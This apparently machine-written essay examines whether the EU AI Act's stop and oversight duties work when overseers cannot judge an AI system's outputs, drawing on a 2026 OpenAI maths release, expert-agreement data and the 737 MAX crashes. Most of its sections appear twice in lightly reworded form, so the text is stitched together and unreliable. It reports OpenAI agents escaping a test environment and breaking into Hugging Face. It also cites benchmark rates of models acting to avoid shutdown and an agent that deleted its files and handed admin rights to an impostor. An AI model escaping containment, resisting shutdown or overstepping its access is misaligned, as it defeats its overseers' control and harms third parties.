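# Whether a duty to stop an AI system means anything when its overseers cannot judge its outputs

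## What do the rules on stopping an AI system require, and of whom?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing. Overseers watch the system while it works and step in when it goes wrong, whether by correcting one answer or by switching the system off. They have to know when to press the button, which becomes hard once the system does its work better than they can check it.

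OpenAI faced a version of this problem in October 2026. On the 6th it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a single sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI controlled both the model and the repository, so it could have withdrawn every paper or switched the model off at any time. The difficult part was knowing which papers to withdraw, and the company did not claim to know whether the rest were sound. It warned that some results without a computer-checked version could have issues, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech,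 Fraser and Grietzer count another fourteen manuscripts that had needed repairs by 10 October, and add that this is normal for frontier mathematics.

The AI Act did not oblige OpenAI to withdraw anything, since proving theorems is not a high-risk use. The case still clearly illustrates the situation the law has to deal with, because OpenAI had complete control over the system but could only sometimes judge its outputs, that is, tell a good output from a bad one before its effects showed.

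### Three ways of being unable to judge

Sometimes the overseer doesn't have enough time. A loan officer who would spot a bad credit decision in half an hour may get one minute. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the OpenAI manuscripts on these grounds, arguing that human attention is finite and that unexamined papers will arrive faster than people can review them. Their paper is a polemic (they call the release industrial pollution), but they have a point about speed. The model took about three hours of computing to produce an average result, while a referee can easily take weeks to review one paper. More reviewers or fewer outputs would help.

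Other overseers have the time but lack the expertise, so they have to rely on someone or something else to check the work. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montréal, discusses that kind of reliance in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that have passed Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, but he says this belief is basically an appeal to authority. From the standpoint of methodological scepticism, he does not know a result to be true until he has studied it and convinced himself. The same applies to any mathematician, even an expert, who has not yet studied the result. But an overseer who lacks the expertise would still have to rely on authority after studying the output, so the remedy is to train the overseer or choose another one.

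That remedy fails when no human has the expertise. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed possible uses of the OpenAI results and wrote of what would happen "if and when" the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers. So he treated that understanding as still to come. For a while at least, some of the papers probably had no human reader who could vouch for them.

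Mathematics has an unusual way around this problem. Leech and colleagues report that about 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For those results, nobody needs to follow the argument, and a person only has to judge whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had asked about. That is a far smaller job, though nobody had confirmed the match when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. A person or a machine still has to read the proofs of the other 58%.

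No tool can check hiring decisions, medical diagnoses or most research the way Lean checks proofs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined one kind of work that is hard to verify, proposals for AI safety research. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when the study counted only judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence. It reached 77% when the study kept only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

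The rate at which experts agree puts a rough limit on their accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two equally good experts each pick it with probability *p*, independently. They then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to 0.53 gives a *p* of about 0.62. If the experts share blind spots, they will agree more often than this formula predicts, so the true *p* would be lower. An overseer who is right 62% of the time has some ability to judge outputs, but that is a weak basis for a safety rule.

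Part of this may be due to lack of time. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Baig and colleagues traced some disagreements to one person having misread the text. Longer reading would presumably raise the 53%. But other disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and more reading probably would not settle those before someone has done the research. The best model tested did not outperform the experts either, matching their labels on only 60% of the pairs. Overseers can therefore be unable to judge a system's outputs even when it is not a superior system, meaning one that does the task better than they do. A superior system makes the difficulty worse, because the most competent judge available may be the system itself.

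### What Article 14 gives the overseer

The AI Act divides responsibility between two main parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority: a bank, say, or a police force. The main rule on oversight is addressed to providers. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, paragraph 4 sets out five things that the system's design must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

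- (a) properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it with a view to catching anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in a given situation not to use the system, or else ignore, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene while the system is running, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (one in which the halted system, and whatever depends on it, causes no further harm).

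Point (c) most clearly depends on the ability to judge outputs, since judging an output mostly means interpreting it correctly. Point (a) requires nearly as much. An anomaly is a departure from what the overseer expects, so detecting one requires sound expectations, and when the system is better than humans at the task, a surprising output may be one that a human would have got wrong. Awareness of automation bias, point (b), takes no expertise in itself. But a radiologist who knows that she over-trusts the software and cannot check it can only trust all its outputs less, including the correct ones.

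Only part of point (d) depends on judging the output. Anyone can decline to use a system in a particular case without reading its output, but reversing an output requires having a view about it. To overturn a loan refusal, for example, the officer has to think that the applicant should have got the money.

Only (e) works in full for an overseer who understands nothing the system has produced, because they can still press a button to halt it. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when several hundred OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face had to notice that something was wrong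 before it could act, and (e) does not help an overseer do that.

Point (e) regulates product design. A provider breaks the rule by shipping a high-risk system that cannot be halted, but an overseer who has a working stop button and watches harm continue for an hour does not break it. The rule creates a power to stop, in the sense of a technical means to interrupt a running system. The overseer can use that power once the deployer grants the authority to do so. A duty to stop is a legal obligation to use the power, or to suspend use of the system, once a stated condition is met, and point (e) states no such condition.

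Perez complains that the requirement does not settle who has the authority to halt a system or at what point, how to recognise a safe state, or who answers for a stop that comes too late. The first complaint is slightly unfair, because Article 14 of the Act refers to the people who have been given the oversight role, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint them. He seems right that the requirement leaves open when they may stop the system.

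The closest thing to guidance on timing is recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs printed ahead of the binding articles. Recitals guide the reading of the articles but do not create duties of their own. According to recital 73, it is essential, "as appropriate", that high-risk systems include mechanisms to guide and inform the overseer, who can then make informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene", or stop a system that does not perform as intended. The drafters saw that overseers would need help deciding when to intervene, and they wanted the product to provide some of it. This is reasonable for a machine that can report its own overheating, but less reassuring when the quality of the system's judgement is in doubt, since a warning mechanism would then have to recognise errors that the system itself did not.

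### Who must stop, and what they have to know

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* places the actual duty to stop on deployers. If they "have reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions may result in its presenting a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale.

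The trigger, meaning the evidence or event that obliges someone to stop, is here the deployer having good grounds to suspect that the system is harmful. The deployer must then suspend the system, even if it later turns out to be harmless. If nothing gives the deployer reason for suspicion, the system can hurt people for months without the duty arising.

No court has decided how much a deployer must know before the duty arises, because the duty does not apply yet. The wording suggests an objective test, which depends on whether the deployer had grounds to conclude that something was wrong, not on whether it did so. The parallel duty on providers supports this interpretation, since it covers those who "consider or have reason to consider" that something is wrong. If so, a deployer that has received many complaints cannot escape the duty by not reading them. But if bad outputs are the only sign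 of trouble, and nobody at the deployer can tell that they are bad, the deployer has no grounds and the duty never arises.

Article 26 only partly addresses overseers' ignorance. Deployers must monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the instructions list the wrong warning signs, a deployer can follow them faithfully and learn nothing. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is a sensible remedy when an overseer lacks expertise, but it doesn't help with a task in which no human has the expertise. For a competent overseer with one minute per case, only the requirement to provide "support" offers much help.

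The Act also defines serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Overseers can recognise a death without judging the system's outputs, although linking it to the system may take some work. Deployers must report a serious incident immediately after identifying it. The sentence on incidents does not itself order a suspension, but such an incident would normally give deployers the "reason to consider" that requires one, though only after the harm has happened.

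Another mismatch is that Article 14 equips individual people, while Article 26(5) binds the deployer, which is usually an organisation. A clerk at a benefits office may have a stop button and suspect something is wrong with the morning's decisions, but the Act does not oblige her to press it. Her employer has the duty to stop, and may not know of her suspicion unless she reports it. The acts also differ, because her button interrupts a running system, whereas the employer's duty is to stop using it, perhaps in every office it has.

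Other rules in Article 26 apply without anyone having to judge a system's outputs. Police who want to search recorded footage for a particular suspect with a biometric identification system generally need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must immediately stop the use linked to that request and delete the personal data connected with it. A public body must also not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is missing from the EU's database and the Act requires it to be registered there. Because these triggers concern paperwork, they are easy to apply but will not catch a properly authorised and registered system that is getting things wrong.

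Providers have the broader corrective duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall covers systems that deployers already have and includes taking them out of service, according to the definitions reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*. A provider that learns that its system presents a risk must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities.

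This duty also depends on knowledge, but the provider can get that knowledge more easily. It built or commissioned the system and may hear from many deployers, so it is better placed to see a pattern. Some kinds of non-conformity are also visible without judging any outputs. For example, a system with no working stop fails (e) however good its answers are. One could also argue that a system whose outputs no overseer can interpret fails (c), so its provider has reason to consider it non-conforming from the day it ships. Providers would reply that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". I do not expect regulators to settle that argument quickly.

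## What do the rules on stopping an AI system require, and of whom?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system while it works and step in when it goes wrong, whether by correcting one answer or by switching the system off. The European Union's AI Act, its general regulation of AI, became law in 2024 and classes certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. To use it well, they need to know when to press it, which becomes hard once the system does its work better than they can check it.

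OpenAI faced a version of this problem in October 2026. On the 6th it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of a single sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI needed no mathematics to withdraw them, since it controlled both the model and the repository and could have withdrawn every paper or switched off the model at any time. The difficult part was knowing which three to withdraw, and the company did not claim to know whether the rest were sound. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), it warned that some results without a computer-checked version could have issues. In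 *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count another fourteen manuscripts that had needed repairs by 10 October, and add that this is normal for frontier mathematics.

The AI Act did not oblige OpenAI to withdraw anything, since proving theorems is not a high-risk use. The case is still a clear example of the situation the law has to deal with. OpenAI fully controlled the system but could not reliably judge its outputs, that is, tell a good output from a bad one before its effects showed.

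### Three ways of being unable to judge

Sometimes the overseer lacks time. A loan officer who would spot a bad credit decision in half an hour may get one minute. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that the OpenAI manuscripts raise this problem, because human attention is finite and a flood of unexamined papers will exceed it. Their paper is a polemic that calls the release industrial pollution, but they have a point about speed. The model took about three hours of computing for an average result, according to Constantin, and a human referee can easily spend weeks on one paper. More reviewers or fewer outputs would help.

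Other overseers have the time but lack the expertise, so they have to rely on someone or something else to check the work. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montréal, discusses this kind of reliance in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that have passed Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But he says this belief is basically an appeal to authority because, from the standpoint of methodological scepticism, he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. The same applies to any mathematician who has not yet studied the result. An overseer without the expertise, however, cannot remedy this by studying the output, so the overseer has to be trained or replaced.

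That remedy fails when no human has the expertise. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed the possible uses of the OpenAI results and wrote of what would happen "if and when" the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers. He therefore treated human understanding of the whole set as still to come. For a while at least, some of the papers probably had no human reader who could have vouched for them.

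Mathematics has an unusual way around this. Leech and colleagues report that about 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For those, nobody needs to follow the argument, and a person only has to judge whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had asked about. That is a far smaller job, though nobody had confirmed the match when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. For the other 58%, a person or a machine still has to read the proof.

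Hiring, medical diagnosis and most research have nothing like Lean. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied proposals for AI safety research, which are also hard to verify. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, about what coin tosses would give. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when the study counted only judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence. It reached 77% once the study kept only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

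How often experts agree puts a rough limit on how accurate they can be. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two equally good experts each pick it with probability *p*, independently. They then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to 0.53 gives a *p* of about 0.62. If the experts share blind spots, they will agree more often than their accuracy warrants, so the true *p* would be lower. An overseer who is right 62% of the time has some ability to judge outputs, but that is a weak basis for a safety rule.

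Lack of time may explain part of this after all. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Baig and colleagues traced some disagreements to one person misreading the text. Longer reading would presumably raise the 53%. But other disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and more reading probably would not settle those before someone has done the research. The models did not outperform the experts either, as the best one in the study matched the researchers' labels on only 60% of the pairs. Overseers can therefore be unable to judge a system's outputs even when it is not a superior system, meaning one that does the task better than its overseers. A superior system makes the difficulty worse, because it may be the most competent judge available.

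### What Article 14 gives the overseer

The AI Act divides responsibility between two main parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority: a bank, say, or a police force. The main rule on oversight binds providers. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, paragraph 4 sets out five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

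- (a) properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it with a view to catching anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in a given situation not to use the system, or else ignore, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene while the system is running, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (one in which the halted system, and whatever depends on it, causes no further harm).

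Point (c) most clearly requires the ability to judge outputs, since correct interpretation is most of what judging an output involves. Point (a) requires nearly as much. An anomaly is a departure from what the overseer expects, so detecting one takes sound expectations, and when the system is better than the overseer, a surprising output may be correct where a human would have been wrong. Point (b), awareness of automation bias, takes no expertise in itself. But a radiologist who knows that she over-trusts the software, and who cannot check it, can only trust all its outputs less, including the correct ones.

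Only part of point (d) requires judging the system's output. Anyone can decline to use a system in a particular case without reading its output, but reversing an output requires having a view about it. To overturn a loan refusal, for example, the officer has to think that the applicant should have got the loan.

Only point (e) works fully for an overseer who understands none of the system's outputs, because the overseer can halt the system by pressing a button. Something similar happened in July 2026, when several hundred OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. But Hugging Face had noticed that something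 was wrong, and point (e) does not help an overseer do that.

Point (e) regulates the design of a product. A provider that ships a high-risk system with no means of halting it breaks the rule, but an overseer who has a working stop button and watches harm continue for an hour does not. Point (e) therefore creates a power to stop, which is the technical means to interrupt a running system and becomes usable once the deployer adds the authority. A duty to stop is a legal obligation to use that power, or to suspend use of the system, once a stated condition holds. Point (e) states no such condition, so it does not create a duty to stop.

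Perez complains that the requirement does not specify who has the authority to halt the system, at what point they can use it, which halted states are safe, or who is responsible if the halt comes too late. He seems right about when the system may be stopped, but he is a little hard on the Act about who may stop it. Article 14 refers to the people who hold the oversight role, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint them.

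The closest thing to guidance on when to stop a system is recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs ahead of the binding articles. According to the recital, it is essential, "as appropriate", that high-risk systems include mechanisms to guide and inform the overseer, so that the overseer can make informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene", or stop a system that does not perform as intended. So the drafters saw the gap and wanted the product to help fill it. This is reasonable for a machine that can report its own overheating, but less reassuring when the quality of the system's judgement is in doubt, since a warning mechanism would then have to recognise errors that the system itself missed. Recitals guide the reading of the articles but do not create duties of their own.

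### Who must stop, and what they have to know

The actual duty to stop falls on deployers. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* applies when they "have reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must then suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale.

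The trigger, meaning the evidence or event that obliges someone to stop, here depends on what the deployer knows rather than on whether the system causes harm. A deployer with good grounds for suspicion must suspend a system even if it later turns out to be harmless. But if nothing gives the deployer reason to suspect a system, it can hurt people for months without the duty arising.

No court has decided how much a deployer must know before the duty arises, because the duty does not apply yet. The wording suggests an objective test, based on whether the deployer had grounds to conclude that something was wrong and not on whether it drew that conclusion. The parallel duty on providers supports this, since it covers those who "consider or have reason to consider" that something is wrong, which implies that the two are different. On that reading, a deployer that has received many complaints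 cannot escape the duty by leaving them unread. But if bad outputs are the only sign of trouble, and nobody at the deployer can tell that they are bad, the deployer has no such grounds and the duty never arises.

Article 26 only partly addresses overseers' ignorance. Deployers must monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the instructions list the wrong warning signs, a deployer can follow them faithfully and learn nothing. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is a sensible requirement where an overseer lacks expertise, but it doesn't help with tasks for which no human has the expertise. If a competent overseer has only one minute per case, the requirement to provide support is the only part that offers much help.

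The Act also defines serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers can recognise a death without judging the system's outputs, although linking it to the system may take some work. They must report a serious incident immediately once they identify it. The sentence on incidents does not itself require suspension, but such an incident would normally give deployers the "reason to consider" that does, though only after the harm has happened.

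Another mismatch is that Article 14 equips individual people to stop a system, while Article 26(5) binds the deployer, which is usually an organisation. A clerk at a benefits office may have a stop button and feel uneasy about the morning's decisions, but the Act does not oblige her to press it. The duty belongs to her employer, which may not know of her unease unless she reports it. That duty is also broader than pressing the button, which interrupts a running system, because the employer must stop using the system, perhaps in all its offices.

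Other rules in Article 26 restrict use without requiring anyone to judge the system's outputs. Police who want to search recorded footage for a particular suspect with a biometric identification system generally need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, and must request it in advance or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must immediately stop the use linked to that request and delete the personal data connected with it. Similarly, a public body must not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU's database. These rules are easy to apply because they depend on authorisation and registration, but for the same reason they do not stop the use of a properly authorised and registered system whose outputs are wrong.

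Providers have the broader corrective duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. AGORA's *EU AI Act* defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall covers systems that deployers already have and includes taking them out of service. A provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities.

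This duty also depends on knowledge, but the knowledge is easier to get. The provider built or commissioned the system and may hear from many deployers, so it is better placed to see a pattern. It can also detect some kinds of non-conformity without judging any outputs. For example, a system with no working stop fails (e) however good its answers are. One could also argue that if no overseer can interpret a system's outputs, the system fails (c), and its provider has reason to consider it non-conforming from the day it ships. Providers would reply that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

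The power to stop a system under Article 14 belongs to the people the deployer appoints, so a public authority holds it only when it is the deployer. Otherwise, regulators receive the reports that Articles 20 and 26 require and act on the companies involved. Like everyone else, they depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it.

### The exception that Parliament wanted

Point (e) could have ended up much narrower. The European Commission's original proposal required only that overseers be able to intervene or to interrupt the system through a stop button. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted Amendment 319, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints beside the Commission's text. The amendment added the halt in a safe state, but it gave overseers these powers "except if the human interference increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance", judged by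 the generally acknowledged state of the art. The final Act keeps the safe state and drops the exception.

If the exception had survived, it would have severely weakened the stop requirement, especially for systems that outperform their overseers, because interfering with such a system usually makes its performance worse. The better the product, the more strongly its provider could have argued that it was too good to need a stop. Someone would also have had to decide whether interference increased the risks, and an overseer who cannot judge the system's outputs is badly placed to do so.

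Still, the worry behind it was fair. Halting some systems is dangerous, and halting a good one means losing its benefits even when the halt is safe. The final text addresses the danger by providing for a halt in a safe state. It does not mention the lost benefits, though "as appropriate and proportionate" may leave room to consider them.

The lawmakers made the clause on stopping firmer between draft and law, but they weakened the clause on understanding. The Commission's draft of point (a) called for overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Parliament preferred "sufficiently understand" and covered only the relevant capacities and limitations, and the final law uses "properly". The weaker wording was probably just realistic, since full understanding is a lot to ask of anyone who works with a modern AI system.

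### When the duties begin, and which systems they miss

None of these duties binds anyone yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I.

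One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. These are supposed to show providers how to comply in practice, and a provider that follows an official one gets a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament service counted only one published by October 2026, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The draft on human oversight was already being developed when AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, issued its own guideline on the subject in December 2025. Providers therefore do not yet have an official technical account of what an adequate stop is.

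The same amending regulation slightly weakened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, and now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent.

The other gap is in the Act's coverage. The Act regulates AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's GPTs or Google's Gemini, by their capability. Even a very capable general-purpose model is therefore not in itself a high-risk system. If a company builds a CV-screening tool on top of one, the tool is a high-risk system, and the company takes on the provider's duties under Article 14 even though it did not train the model and may understand it poorly. For the most capable models themselves, the Commission can ask the provider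 to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it under *Article 93, EU AI Act*, but this measure involves no overseer or stop button. OpenAI's mathematics model is even further from the Act's reach, because OpenAI has not released it and the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market.

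## Does using a stop really take no expertise?

Using the stop in point (e) of Article 14 only helps if the moment is right and if halting the system does less harm than letting it run. An overseer can press the button without understanding the system, but can misjudge both the timing and the harm.

According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Recognising when to act is different from knowing what the stop will do. A worker may be right that a chemical reactor is overheating and still cause an explosion by cutting the power. Gaube and colleagues partly account for this, since their most demanding standard requires oversight to also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces.

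Perez puts four questions to any technology that someone may have to halt:

- What can people stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in making that decision?

Evidence and knowledge differ in practice. If a train passenger smells smoke, the smell is evidence. Whose knowledge counts determines whether her word is enough to halt the train or a member of staff has to confirm it first.

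### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez's easiest case is the red button beside an escalator. The danger is easy to see, anyone present may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. People do not always press it, as a death in Massachusetts in 2026 showed, but this is rarely because they don't understand escalators. Even this stop carries some risk, because an abrupt halt can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure people. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

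The rider needs no expertise because engineers used theirs to build a machine that people can stop at almost any moment without making things worse.

Nobody has built a stop for a chemical plant that takes no expertise to use. A running plant holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and an abrupt halt can cause the toxic release it was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, following written procedures, with automatic systems that trip at thresholds engineers fixed in advance. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state let any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This division is sensible because the person who notices a leak may not know what closing a valve will do.

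Training does not guarantee that operators will read the evidence correctly. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure. The operators blamed a familiar buildup of condensate, mostly water, in the pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Stopping one train changes what is safe for the trains behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, if a train stopped on the line, the guard at the rear had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail, which went off under the next train's wheels and warned its driver. Today, pulling the alarm between stations alerts the driver but does not brake the train. The passenger may have seen smoke in the carriage, but the driver knows whether the train is in a tunnel and can stop at once or keep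 going until people can get out at a platform.

Passengers may not know that the alarm works this way. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm, and nothing seemed to happen. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as its designers intended, but nobody had told the passengers that the message had got through.

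Perez's hardest case is the AI agent, a system that uses software tools to plan and carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The danger may be hard to see, because an agent can drift away from its task through steps that each look reasonable. The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it, and knowledge of what is going wrong is scattered among them and the users.

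Unlike an escalator, an agent can also act to defeat the stop. Perez notes that in one benchmark of realistic scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour to avoid shutdown was about 16%, far below the 79% to 97% that some models reached in scenarios designed to provoke it, but still too high. He also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that anyone can stop is therefore also a hazard, so the escalator's stop, which anyone can use, is a poor model for an agent's.

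Many uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk fall outside this progression. An employer can halt a CV-screening tool about as safely as an escalator, since applications wait until someone reads them. But no bystander can see the harm when the tool wrongly rejects a good candidate, so the overseer knows roughly what the stop will do but has little idea when to use it. A plant operator, by contrast, can have a clear alarm but a dangerous shutdown.

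### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted on readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. Pilots could disable it with two cutout switches, which cut off the stabiliser's electric drive, but they then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing had not described MCAS in the manuals or training that Lion Air's pilots received.

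One Lion Air crew stopped it anyway. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers their flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column started shaking, which warns of a stall, and the two pilots' speed readings disagreed. The captain worked out that his own instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, noticed that the aircraft was diving. The captain then saw the stabiliser move nose-down whenever the first officer stopped adjusting it. After this had happened three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

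The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which pilots memorise the first steps, and used the cutout switches about eight minutes after take-off. A few minutes later he switched the drive back on. The nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he cut the drive off again and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

He managed this without knowing that MCAS existed or having to diagnose the fault, which supports the view that a stop takes little expertise. But he needed knowledge that a passenger would have lacked, both to recognise that the stabiliser was moving without any command from the pilots and to fly the aircraft once the drive was off.

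He did not pass on what he had learned. He recorded the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a pressure warning light in the maintenance log, but left out the shaking column and his use of the cutout switches.

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Flight 610, with a different crew and the same fault. The flight lasted about eleven minutes. The column shook again, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed again. The captain asked for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. The first officer took more than a minute to find it, at one point reporting that there was no such checklist, and then spent more than two and a half minutes working through it. Using the checklist was a reasonable response to the alerts, but it did nothing about the stabiliser.

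Meanwhile MCAS was pushing the nose down. The flight recorder shows 21 activations in just over five minutes, starting at about 6.25 a.m., and the pilots countered every one by adjusting the stabiliser back up. The captain also called an engineer to the cockpit and asked someone to look at what was happening. Then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter and did not keep up. By the end the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. He warned the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was arranging an altitude with air traffic control, told him it was OK. The recording ended 18 seconds later, just over a minute after the handover, and all 189 people on board died.

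This crew had the switches and about six minutes of repeated evidence that something was moving the stabiliser, but they did not make the connection the previous captain had made. They faced several alarms at once, most of which pointed to the instruments, and they did not know of any software that could produce both problems.

Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as a faulty MCAS would, but did not reproduce the shaking column or the speed and altitude alerts that a bad sensor would also set off. On Flight 610, the movement came in bursts and stopped each time the pilots corrected it, so it probably looked less like the fault they had trained for. KNKT found that assumptions like Boeing's were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", as quoted in AirlineRatings'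 *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator sent out instructions on unwanted nose-down movement, so crews had some warning before the next accident. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The left sensor had shown an angle of 74.5 degrees while the right showed 15.3. This crew did use the cutout switches. But KNKT, summarising the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary findings, reports that moving the stabiliser by hand did not work. The crew lost control, and the crash killed 157 people, by AirInsight's count.

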